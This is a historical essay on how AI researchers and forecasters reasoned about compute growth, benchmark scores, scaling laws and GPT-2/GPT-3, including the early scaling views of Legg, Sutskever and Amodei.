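Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that people should, by default, interpret the fast growth in compute pessimistically. They could see roughly how much AI had improved, so if they had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they must have overestimated how much progress each increase in compute had produced.

Compute doubled about 18 times between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a period of between five and six years. Someone who thought it was doubling every two years would have credited all the progress in that period to about 3 doublings, a third to each. After learning that there had been 18, they would have to credit each with only an eighteenth, one-sixth as much. If compute then went back to doubling every two years, the same amount of progress would take another 18 doublings, or 36 years. This illustration assumes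 that compute caused all the progress and that every doubling contributed equally.

Garfinkel agreed with Carey that such fast growth could not last. He argued that if compute was a main driver of progress, people should expect progress to slow fairly soon, and to be underwhelmed by how far AI had come by then.

Garfinkel pointed out that people usually treat rapidly rising research costs as bad news. In drug development, spending has grown exponentially and the technology has become more powerful, but new drugs have not arrived any faster. People in the industry worry about this trend, which they call "Eroom's Law" ("Moore" spelled backwards). He wanted clear and compelling reasons for treating AI differently.

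He described one possible reason, which requires all of the following to be true:

- People can estimate how much compute would match the human brain without relying on the recent rate of progress.
- That much compute will become available before the growth stops.
- Having it would be nearly enough to train systems quickly to do a large share of what people do.

The last condition is close to the scaling hypothesis. If all three held, OpenAI's data would bring the date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. But Garfinkel thought it was very difficult to argue convincingly for all three together. He also noted that the data covered only the best-funded projects, whose computing power might matter less than the amount available to a typical talented researcher.

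### Does the total matter more than the rate of return?

*On AI and Compute*, a reply written in March 2019, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many people interested in AI safety post. Its writer expressed the disagreement as

capability = compute × algorithms.

If people had underestimated compute, they must also have been wrong about capability or algorithms. Garfinkel had lowered his opinion of the algorithms. The writer agreed that this was probably the right default, but replied that people might have underestimated capability instead, since nobody could measure it precisely.

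The writer mainly objected that compute might pass the level of the human brain before its growth ended, even if each doubling brought little progress. The writer also used lower estimates for the brain than Carey's median, arguing that simulating neurons in detail takes far more computation than the useful work they do. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, a childhood takes about 66,000 petaflop/s-days, only 35 times what AlphaGo Zero used. The writer expected a training run of that size within five years even if the trend slowed, but thought AGI might then have to wait for better algorithms.

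By the same estimate, systems like AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, had about as much computing power as a blackbird's brain. The writer took this as a reason to expect more impressive results as compute approached the human level. But one reader thought blackbirds were much more impressive than AlphaZero. Blackbirds act in the real world, where they have far more choices than in a game, and they cannot practice millions of times, because a serious mistake kills them. The reader concluded that if AlphaZero had as much computing power as a blackbird, its algorithms must be much worse than the bird's.

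Another reader asked whether Garfinkel would be right if people had a reliable measure of how far AI was from human level. The writer said yes, as long as they knew AI's position on that measure and its rate of progress before they saw OpenAI's data. The reader made AI forecasts by extrapolating from a general sense of progress, and thought such forecasts should move later if the forecaster had not known how fast compute was growing.

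This exchange shows that Garfinkel's argument is sound for someone who extrapolates from visible progress and had assumed that compute was growing slowly. It is much weaker for someone who starts from a threshold, such as the amount of computation the brain does, and estimates when AI will reach it.

None of the three posts used learning curves, though Baidu's 2017 study had already measured directly how much performance improved with more data. In January 2020, OpenAI's "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" did the same for training compute, so researchers no longer had to infer its effect by comparing AlexNet with AlphaGo Zero.

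### The trend after 2018

GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. It appeared 31 months later, long enough for nine doublings at the rate OpenAI had found. A run that kept up with that trend would have used more than 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, or about a million petaflop/s-days.

The shortfall looks much smaller when measured from a line fitted to all of OpenAI's systems. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) used such a line to calculate that the largest run should have used about 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 appeared, and they thought the trend had continued more or less uninterrupted. Extending their line backward gives only about 36 petaflop/s-days for October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used about 50 times that amount, so much of the apparent slowdown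 came from starting the comparison at an exceptionally large run.

The record for the largest training run also understates how quickly compute was growing in language modeling. OpenAI estimated that the original transformer, a translation system from June 2017, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. GPT-3 took about 41,000 times as much. In three years, the largest language models overtook the game-playing programs in training compute, while the overall record only doubled.

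In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the trend again from 123 notable systems and found that the compute of ordinary systems had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2010. In late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, large companies trained a few systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as usual. Compute in that group doubled about every 9.9 months, but the estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 16 systems, and the plausible range is 7.7 to 17.1 months.

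OpenAI had drawn one line that began with ordinary systems and ended with exceptionally large ones, so it was steeper than the trend in either group. Sevilla and colleagues were not certain that the two groups were distinct, but their larger dataset is a better basis for estimating a growth rate than OpenAI's 15 systems.

A longer doubling time greatly changes Carey's answer. The table applies the corrected version of his formula to a company with a $10 million run and a $20 billion limit.

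| Doubling time of compute | Time for the cost to rise tenfold | Years until a run costs $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 1.1 to 1.3 years | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| 6 months | 1.9 to 2.8 years | 6.4 to 9.4 |
| 10 months | 3.6 to 9.0 years | 12 to 30 |

Epoch AI, the research group behind the 2022 dataset, repeated Carey's analysis with a six-month doubling. It found that growth could continue at that rate for about 8, 12 or 18 more years, depending on how quickly chips improved, and considered 8 the most likely. Eight more years would extend the trend to 2030, while Carey's range began around 2022.

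The new estimate weakens Garfinkel's argument but does not reverse it. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the compute of an ordinary system would have doubled about 11 times between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Each doubling would then account for about an eleventh of the progress, more than an eighteenth but still much less than a third.

### The AI winter that people expected by 2025

Some people went further and predicted an AI winter, a period when interest in AI and funding for it collapse. One participant in a later LessWrong discussion remembered hearing at least a few people argue this between about 2018 and 2021. They reasoned that if the computing power used for training kept doubling every 3.4 months, a training run would cost around $1 trillion by 2025. The trend would therefore have to end by then, and a winter would follow unless AGI arrived first.

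This is one person's memory, and it doesn't show how common the argument was. But *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, an online post written after GPT-3, contains similar arithmetic. It projected that the largest training run would cost $10 million to $100 million in 2021 and that this cost would grow tenfold each year, reaching $10 billion to $100 billion in 2024. The post used these figures only to show that the trend could not last. Lohn and Musser reached the same conclusion in January 2022. They projected that the cost of the largest run would exceed US GDP in June 2026, and only 11 months later even if the compute available per dollar doubled every two years.

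The premise that chips would improve too slowly to keep the trend affordable was correct. Carey had assumed that computation would become ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. According to Epoch AI, the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes a little under six years.

Nobody has yet spent enough to test Carey's limits. A chart of Epoch AI's estimates in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept rising at the same rate. These figures cover only the final run, while Carey's $10 million included trial runs, and the difference can be large. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for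 research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training of models it released. Even the full $5 billion is a quarter of Carey's limit for a single run.

If anything, Carey set the limit for companies too low. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. This total covers the whole company, not a single training run, but it shows that a company can spend much more on computing than Amazon's or Google's entire research budget in 2017. There are signs of strain, though. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies would exceed their cash from operations by the end of the year.

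The prediction of an AI winter depended on the 3.4-month doubling time, and that premise failed. A trend that fast did have to end, and the largest training runs were no longer growing at that rate when GPT-3 appeared. But growth continued at a rate that companies could afford for much longer. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled roughly every five months.

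People were also wrong to assume that slower growth in the compute used for the largest training runs would make progress disappointing. GPT-3 surprised people after the record for training compute had only doubled in two and a half years. Returns to compute were also better than the 2020 scaling laws implied, because those laws recommended too little training data.

The largest training runs eventually came close to the median estimate for a human childhood. Epoch AI lists xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, a little below Carey's 6.6 million, and it came more than three years after the date the 2018 trend implied. The Effective Altruism Forum reply gave a lower threshold of 66,000 petaflop/s-days. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from GPT-3, they would have passed that threshold in 2022, well within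 the five years the writer had allowed.

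## Why did safety researchers distrust benchmark gains?

High scores on benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing AI systems, had been poor evidence of general intelligence. Programs had beaten the best human players at chess and then Go without being able to do much else, so people who had followed AI for years had learned to discount each new record. This was sensible for benchmark scores but less so for a language model's loss, which the same papers often reported.

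### High scores without understanding

A program can score well without learning what a person would learn from the same task. Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, gave the example of DeepMind's program for Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The program found the excellent strategy of tunneling through the wall and letting the ball bounce around behind it. But its paddle jerked about instead of staying where the ball would land, so the program had apparently not learned how the ball bounces. Constantin called this creative learning but not conceptual learning.

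Image classifiers that scored close to human accuracy could also mislabel a photograph after someone changed its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Safety researchers knew this problem well. The Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest of safety research, listed two new papers on it in the issue that covered GPT-2.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen explains such failures by calling neural networks lazy. They memorize examples and learn superficial patterns first because that is easiest. If the training data are too limited, a network may never learn anything more, even though it scores well. Branwen also cites CoinRun and Procgen, video games with computer-generated levels. Programs trained on hundreds of levels solved those levels and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to manage levels they had never seen. A failure on altered inputs was therefore good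 evidence about that network, but weaker evidence about one trained on more varied data.

Even when a score was sound, nobody knew how much general ability it represented. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage took benchmark trends seriously enough to make public forecasts from them, and he later scored his 2017 forecasts. He had given an 80% chance that the best median score across Atari games would end the year between 300% and 500% of a human tester's, and a 60% chance that it would be between 400% and 500%. Both forecasts came true. He had also given a 70% chance of superhuman play on a single hard game, Montezuma's Revenge, but that forecast was wrong.

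But Brundage did not think such trends measured progress toward AGI. In a passage Constantin quotes, he wrote that most progress had been toward "general approaches for building narrow systems" and that this did not imply much progress toward general systems.

### Constantin's survey of AI progress

In January 2017, Sarah Constantin, a data scientist, published a survey of how much deep learning had improved performance and whether the improvement was more than one would expect from faster computers. She collected published results in several fields and looked for a break in the trend when deep learning arrived.

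| Field | Measure | Did deep learning beat the earlier trend? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | No. The best programs did not use it, and a deep learning program from 2015 played at the level of the late 1990s |
| Go | Elo rating | Not clearly, since AlphaGo also used far more hardware and data |
| Atari games | Score relative to a human tester | Unclear, because there were no earlier programs to compare |
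| Image recognition | Accuracy | Yes, from 2012 |
| Speech recognition | Word errors | Yes, from 2011 |
| Translation | Overlap with a human translation | Unclear |
| Analogies, question answering and recognizing paraphrases | Accuracy | No |

Constantin concluded that returns to processing power were linear at best. She thought they were roughly linear in games and weaker in image recognition. She suspected they were weaker in language too, but was not confident.

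The result for games depends on the scale. In chess and Go, exponential growth in hardware produced only steady growth in Elo rating, which sounds like diminishing returns. But Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. If player A has a rating *d* points higher than player B, then

A's expected score ÷ B's expected score = 10^(*d*/400).

A player with a 400-point Elo lead can expect to score ten times as much as its opponent. If each tenfold increase in hardware adds *s* points, the ratio of their expected scores grows in proportion to hardware^(*s*/400), which is a power law like those in the scaling papers. Ten times the hardware multiplies the ratio by ten if *s* is 400, but only by about three if *s* is 200.

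Constantin's result for images had a similar problem. She first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing, then added a correction at the top of the essay. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as a system gets close. If the error rate halves from 16% to 8%, then to 4% and 2%, accuracy rises by 8 points, then 4, then 2. On a logarithmic scale, image recognition had improved at a roughly steady rate from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012.

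Her evidence on processing power and images came from a Baidu chart of how quickly a network trained on different numbers of chips. The chart shows how much time extra chips save but, unlike a scaling law, it doesn't show how much better a larger network would become with more data.

The usual benchmark for translation, BLEU, probably missed real progress. It counts how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. Constantin found no clear improvement in BLEU scores from neural networks. The best Arabic-to-English score in a well-known contest was 0.48 in 2008 and about 0.4 in 2012, and Google's new neural system scored 0.404 for English to French in 2016. But these figures came from different tests, and people who compared Google's old and new translations rated the new ones much better.

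Constantin found no evidence in recent progress that the algorithms of the time could become general, though she left the possibility open. She also looked for estimates of how well systems applied what they had learned in one field to another, and found none. She most needed that measurement to answer her question, and its absence justifies her caution better than any of the trends do.

Her finding on language was fair for its time, though it quickly went out of date. She wrote five months before the transformer appeared, and in 2017 the blogger nostalgebraist, who later worked extensively with language models, also noted that neural networks could not handle language the way they handled images.

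MIRI summarized the survey in its newsletter in early 2017, where safety researchers could easily come across it. The same issue quoted JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, which saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI. One LessWrong participant, who had been alarmed by progress on Atari games and Go, wrote that rereading Constantin's posts had slightly reversed that alarm. Eckersley and Nasser also included Constantin's data in a public collection, in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, alongside earlier work by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. So people interested in AI's future were tracking progress carefully, but mostly through benchmarks.

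### Did incentives inflate claims that AGI was near?

In 2019, Jessica Taylor, who had left MIRI two years earlier, gave a different reason for distrust. In an essay that called short AI timelines a scam, she argued that people had incentives to say AGI was near whether or not the evidence supported the claim.

One incentive was money. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the Human Brain Project received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union. Another incentive was fear of rivals. In the 1980s Japan's Fifth Generation project, which tried to build AI on logic programming, alarmed Americans into starting their own programs and then failed to meet its goals. Taylor had heard people concerned about AI risk make a similar argument, that they had to develop AGI before somebody less careful did.

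Taylor also thought that researchers punished critics. When Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, repeated his view that deep learning could not reason, several researchers replied that everyone already knew this, or that he should offer a solution. She pointed out that neither reply showed he was wrong.

Her readers raised several objections:

- Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, objected to calling unconscious bias a scam. Most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked at nonprofits, and he thought she could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias toward long timelines.
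- Another reader said that most AI researchers expected AGI to be far away, and that many of them feared losing credibility and funding if a bubble of hype burst.
- A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, argued that it can be rational to plan mainly for early AGI without thinking it the likeliest case. People with specific technical reasons to expect AGI soon might also keep quiet, for fear of speeding it up.

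The bias could therefore have run in either direction, and Taylor did not measure it. She left the technical case mostly to Marcus and did not discuss learning curves, which are harder to inflate than a predicted date because other groups can repeat the measurements. By late 2019, researchers at Baidu and MIT had independently found similar curves. Her argument works better as a warning against trusting executives' forecasts, such as those in a survey she cited, in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

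One participant in the discussion had worked on practical uses of deep learning and worried about hype. Six years later, the participant admitted to having been "way too bearish" about AI's economic impact, and thought AI's boosters, whatever their motives, had been right in 2019 that people underrated it.

### What people wrote about GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It was about ten times larger than its predecessor and was trained on about ten times as much text. It could also attempt tasks it had not been specifically trained for. For example, if a user added "TL;DR:" after an article, GPT-2 would produce a rough summary. This was a first small piece of evidence on whether learning in one area would carry over to others, a question Constantin could not answer.

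Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who wrote much of the Alignment Newsletter, was impressed. He had expected such results to take more than a tenfold increase in data and model size. He thought they gave "a lot of support" to the hypothesis that enough compute and diverse data could produce generally capable AI. He suggested that text might be such good training material because a general system might have to learn from hundreds of thousands of different tasks, and predicting varied text involves many of them at once, such as answering questions and translating.

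Branwen's *February 2019 News* (2019) also credited the larger model with large gains. Scott Alexander considered GPT-2 a significant step toward AGI because he thought intelligence is largely prediction. In a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily, he compared the best AI of 2019 to "a brain running at 5% capacity".

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, and that many thought the model was nothing special.

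Constantin's reaction was more mixed. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, she called the model "disturbingly good". Its sample texts looked completely normal when she skimmed them, and some of her acquaintances could not find mistakes even when asked to. But when she read closely, she found unicorns that had one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and a human brain with a volume of 1.5 cubic centimeters. She concluded that machine learning could do the effortless pattern recognition that people do while half paying attention, but generally could not do explicit reasoning.

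She was right about GPT-2's mistakes, but a list of mistakes describes only one model at one size. Shah was more interested in how much had changed since the previous model.

In a LessWrong thread, *Implications of GPT-2*, the two approaches led people to argue about different questions. The thread's author thought a future version might imitate safety researchers well enough to help solve the alignment problem. A skeptic replied that GPT-2 probably could not even sort the list 3, 1, 2, 2. Another participant tried the small public version and reported that its lists were somewhat more sorted than not. The skeptic then proposed a harder test, finding the median of 9, 2, 1, 6 and 8, and the other participant complained that the skeptic was moving the goalposts. The skeptic had good reason to change the test, since "2, 3" may appear more often online than "3, 2". But neither test could show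 what a larger model would do. After GPT-3 appeared, someone returned to the thread to point out that it could do arithmetic.

Much of the public argument was instead about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model because people might misuse it. Shah wrote that this debate had raged on Twitter for days. The March newsletter from MIRI (2019) quoted OpenAI's explanation at length and linked to an article that discussed it together with MIRI's own secrecy.

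### Why GPT-3 disappointed a close observer

In late May 2020, nostalgebraist (2020) published a critique called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. He had used GPT-2 enthusiastically and ran a chatbot based on it. He considered GPT-2 arguably a fundamental advance because it showed how much a larger transformer could do when few people knew this, whereas GPT-3 showed the same thing again at a larger scale.

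Nostalgebraist also thought the GPT-3 paper tested the model badly. It emphasized "few-shot" learning, in which the prompt contains some solved examples of a task. On SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests, one example helped, but further examples added little. For arithmetic, the researchers supplied 50 examples, and nostalgebraist asked what anyone who could add would learn from the fiftieth. The paper gave little attention to an experiment he found much more remarkable. The researchers told GPT-3 the meanings of invented words, such as "farduddle", meaning to jump up and down very fast, and asked for sentences that used them. GPT-3 succeeded in all six attempts, but they never ran a larger test.

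Daniel Kokotajlo, who had written about forecasting for AI Impacts, replied that the paper had confirmed a prediction suggested by the work on GPT-2, that larger models of the same design would become more capable and more general. nostalgebraist agreed that the trend had continued and said he would have predicted it from the previous large models, but he disagreed about how much it mattered.

In the same discussion, he contrasted GPT-3's few-shot scores with its loss. The scores varied greatly from task to task, and on some tasks they had almost stopped improving with size. The loss was "remarkably smooth and predictable" up to 175 billion parameters.

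Branwen agreed that the standard benchmarks showed nothing dramatic, but blamed the benchmarks. Nobody could have guessed from GPT-3's scores that it would write funny and inventive text, or a programming tutorial that mostly worked. Branwen wanted researchers to develop tests of this kind of flexibility. But "funny and inventive" is a personal judgment, and people may be too easily impressed, as Constantin had found when she skimmed GPT-2's samples.

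### Benchmark scores and loss as evidence

If loss falls smoothly across models of many sizes, that is good evidence that a somewhat larger model will predict text better. But a benchmark score also depends on how the questions are worded, what counts as a correct answer and how close the score already is to the maximum.

Changing the prompt alone could make a large difference to a model's score. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, one user closed half the gap between GPT-3 and specially trained models by rewriting the prompt. The researcher janus found that GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in ordinary English. It was correct 50% of the time when given ten solved examples, and 76% when given no examples but a prompt written like Python documentation.

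The distrust of benchmarks was partly right, but it was a poor reason to doubt that loss would keep falling. Bisk and his colleagues, who were language researchers, made that mistake. There is less direct evidence that safety researchers did. Constantin wrote before most of the scaling studies existed, and Taylor did not discuss them.

One reader of nostalgebraist's critique said they had known about some of the earlier large models but "didn't quite believe it, deep down", and had expected some unknown catch to stop the trend. GPT-3 raised the reader's confidence from 60% to 90% that language models could be scaled up. It raised their probability that transformative AI was less than five years away only from about 20% to 30%.

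### How much ability does a lower loss buy?

The gap between those two changes is reasonable, because a forecast of loss is not a forecast of ability. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist breaks the case for reaching AGI by scaling language models into four claims:

1. More compute and data will continue to lower the loss.
2. The loss might fall all the way to the limit set by the randomness of text itself.
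3. A model that reached that limit would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter.

He accepted the first three and doubted the fourth. The scaling laws mattered a great deal if models needed ten times the compute to become noticeably smarter, but hardly at all if they needed 10^100 times as much. The most important abilities might also depend on eliminating the last tiny fraction of the loss, which no affordable model would do.

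People who believed the fourth claim usually pointed out that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist replied that prompting was too unreliable to measure how much smarter it was. On most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. Either GPT-3 had abilities that the prompts failed to bring out, or the additional size had helped very little. janus found that without examples, GPT-3 often failed at translation because it did not attempt to translate. The examples may have mainly shown which task to do, so a larger model's better score could partly come from identifying the task more reliably.

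On this basis, nostalgebraist expected larger models to be useful but "banal", and to remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning. By the time he published the draft in November 2021, he no longer fully endorsed all of it. Later systems reason much better than he expected, but scale alone does not explain the improvement, because companies also added reinforcement learning to text prediction.

janus replied that smooth progress could still produce sudden changes in what a model can do. Suppose that a task requires 100 tokens in a row without a fatal mistake, and that the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability *p*^100.

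| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

On a benchmark that gave credit only for finished tasks, a model with 90% accuracy on each token would score almost zero. Scores would then jump as accuracy rose further, even if accuracy on each token had improved steadily.

nostalgebraist found this a good argument but noted that ordinary writing also takes many steps and had improved gradually. He suggested that even small models chose acceptable words almost every time, and that a slightly odd word rarely ruined a whole text. The sudden change would come only on tasks where accuracy was passing through the critical range. To predict one, a forecaster would have to know how many steps a task takes and how many mistakes it allows, and a loss curve gives neither.

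## Who bet on scaling early, and on what grounds?

Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei were among the earliest believers in scaling. Legg forecast AGI from the growth of computing power in 2009, shortly before he co-founded DeepMind. Sutskever and Amodei developed their views later, mostly at OpenAI. The three men's views differed somewhat, and some of what we know about them comes from interviews they gave years later, after scaling had succeeded.

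### Legg's forecast of AGI by about 2028

Legg made his most detailed forecast, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), while studying neuroscience at University College London. He plotted the speeds of the world's fastest computers over 50 years, extended the trend, and expected about 10^18 operations a second by 2020. At full speed, a computer that fast could do all the arithmetic in GPT-3's training in under four days. He thought roughly human-level AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025. His mean estimate was 2028, and he was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

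But Legg did not think faster computers were enough. He wrote that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms", and that more computing power would help people search for them. Neuroscience encouraged him, because experts told him they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards. The cortex was a harder problem, and he found it difficult to tell how much progress neuroscientists were making. But he guessed that within ten years machine learning researchers would develop networks that could do its job.

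This is closer to the weak form of the scaling hypothesis than the strong one. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen describes the weak form using Legg's phrase about computing power as a tool for hunting algorithms.

Legg also discussed what his forecast meant for safety in a talk in London on 31 October 2009, which Wood (2009) described in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. In Legg's scenario, many groups would be working on brain-like AI by the early 2020s, using desktop machines that did 10^15 operations a second. The most promising groups would then get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster, and their programs might suddenly become superintelligent. Legg expected that nobody would by then have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", the usual name at the time for AI that is reliably safe.

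Carl Shulman, who was concerned about AI risk, was unconvinced by the forecast. In the comments on Legg's post, he asked how Legg could be 90% confident in an 18-year window when equally knowledgeable people disagreed. He gave the example of Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher with expertise in both AI and neuroscience. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted they were probably an unrepresentative group.

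Shulman's objection was good because a chart of computer speeds could not justify such a narrow range when the forecast also depended on somebody finding the right algorithms.

Legg later gave a somewhat different account of his reasons. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder) — 2028 AGI, superhuman alignment, new architectures*, he said he had formed his view around 2001, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He reasoned that as computing power and data grew exponentially, algorithms that could use both would become more valuable, so people would probably find them. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

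Legg's later argument describes what happened better than his 2009 post, which relies heavily on neuroscience and does not discuss the growth of data. He may have had both arguments in mind all along, but the later one comes from his recollection. The forecast itself is better documented. Patel quoted a 2011 blog post in which Legg gave the same mean and most likely year, and in 2023 Legg still put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%.

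### How Sutskever changed his mind

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, did not at first think computing power was the main obstacle to building AI. In February 2016, he told Musk, another co-founder, that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He said computers might also be too slow, but there was no way to tell. He thought large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than talented people. This was close to what MIRI had written in 2013. OpenAI (2024) published some of Sutskever's emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post about its dispute with Musk.

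By June 2017 Sutskever had become much more interested in hardware. He attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. Large clusters had previously let a company run many experiments at once, but not a single large one quickly, so universities could still compete with Google. By 2017 researchers could combine hundreds of chips to run an experiment 100 times larger than one machine could handle, in about the same time.

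His best example was OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2. Each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the team was training very small networks on a simplified version with one player on each side. He expected the full game, with five players on each side, to need experiments at least ten times larger. He predicted that OpenAI would master the simplified version within a month. OpenAI took two months, and in August its program beat the world's best players.

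Sutskever gave a fuller argument in an email of 12 July 2017. He wrote that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been "right all along" but had needed modern hardware to work. He added that breakthroughs had usually come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of their ideas if they wait longer. Hardware speed therefore limited what they could discover.

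He still thought researchers were missing several key ideas, including how to make a system use what it had learned about one thing to learn another, become curious, look for deep causes and adapt to unfamiliar situations. But he expected them to find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware, much as physicists would make discoveries with a big enough particle accelerator. Moravec had made a similar argument in 1998.

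On this basis, Sutskever thought people could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He also made several forecasts, and many were much too optimistic:

- Within three years, robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there would be convincing chatbots. By July 2020, the chatbots were the only one that had arguably arrived.
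- By the end of August 2017, OpenAI would completely solve the problem of images altered to fool a classifier. Researchers were still publishing papers on this problem in 2019.
- In as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI if researchers had the right algorithm, which would take another two to four years of experiments to find.

Sutskever also expected the algorithm to come from programs competing with one another in simulated worlds, and he did not mention predicting text as a route to AGI. His argument would have supported spending heavily on computers, but not building GPT-3 in particular.

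The view most often associated with Sutskever comes from an interview that Branwen quotes. Sutskever said that the necessary ideas already existed, but that data and computing power were missing, as was "conviction" that combining them would work. He mentioned supervised data (examples that people have labeled), so he was probably describing image recognition around 2012, when he helped create AlexNet. The quotation is a poor guide to what he thought AGI needed in 2016 or 2017, because he said in emails from both years that important ideas were missing.

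### OpenAI's search for billions of dollars

OpenAI's leaders say they realized in early 2017 that AGI would need vast amounts of computing power. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), a March 2024 post signed by Brockman, Sutskever and others, they recalled trying to calculate how much it might need. They concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could attract. In total, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

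In July 2017, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should become a for-profit company doing AI research and hardware, starting in 2018. Musk and the other founders then negotiated over a new structure, but he wanted majority ownership and control, and they refused. He left in February 2018. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. In March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company within the nonprofit that could take money from investors but capped their profits.

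OpenAI published this history while Musk was suing it, to show that he had agreed to a for-profit company. It chose which emails to release and blacked out parts of them. But the remaining text from 2017 supports the main point. Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, then increase hardware spending exponentially each year. The emails are weaker support for the exact date and for the figure of billions of dollars a year. The earliest 2017 email is from June, and Sutskever estimated that the larger cluster would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year.

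Branwen interpreted OpenAI's 2019 change as a startup's bet that the scaling hypothesis was true. OpenAI had no rich owner like Google, so it needed investors to pay for larger models, and impressive models could attract more investment. Branwen also thought OpenAI had little to lose, because it could never have beaten DeepMind by using DeepMind's methods.

OpenAI concentrated more of its resources on scaling with GPT-3. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), the company gave Amodei 50% to 60% of its computing power for the project. The profile puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars, several times Branwen's estimate of about $5 million, which covers only the final training run and not the research that led up to it.

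### Amodei and the "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei's belief in scaling began with speech recognition. He had studied physics and biology before he joined Baidu in November 2014, where the researcher Andrew Ng had a budget of $100 million. Amodei told Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* that his team's task was to build the best speech recognition system it could with plenty of data and chips, and that nobody expected him to invent a clever new method. He saw very consistent improvements when he added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data.

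At first Amodei assumed this was a peculiarity of speech recognition. Shortly before OpenAI began, he met Sutskever, who told him that "the models, they just want to learn." Between 2014 and 2017, Amodei saw similar patterns in other areas, including Dota and robotics. He thought robotics, which many people considered a counterexample, only lacked data, and he saw the same improvement where data existed.

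He described his general conclusion in a document for colleagues called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He is the main source for its contents. In his 2026 interview with Patel, he said he thought it had listed seven factors, which he still considers decisive: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, training time, an objective that works at very large scale (such as predicting text or earning a reward for reaching a goal), and two factors related to "normalization or conditioning", which keep the calculations stable. The document covered more than language models. At the time, people at OpenAI were also working on robotics and games, and some researchers treated reasoning as a separate problem.

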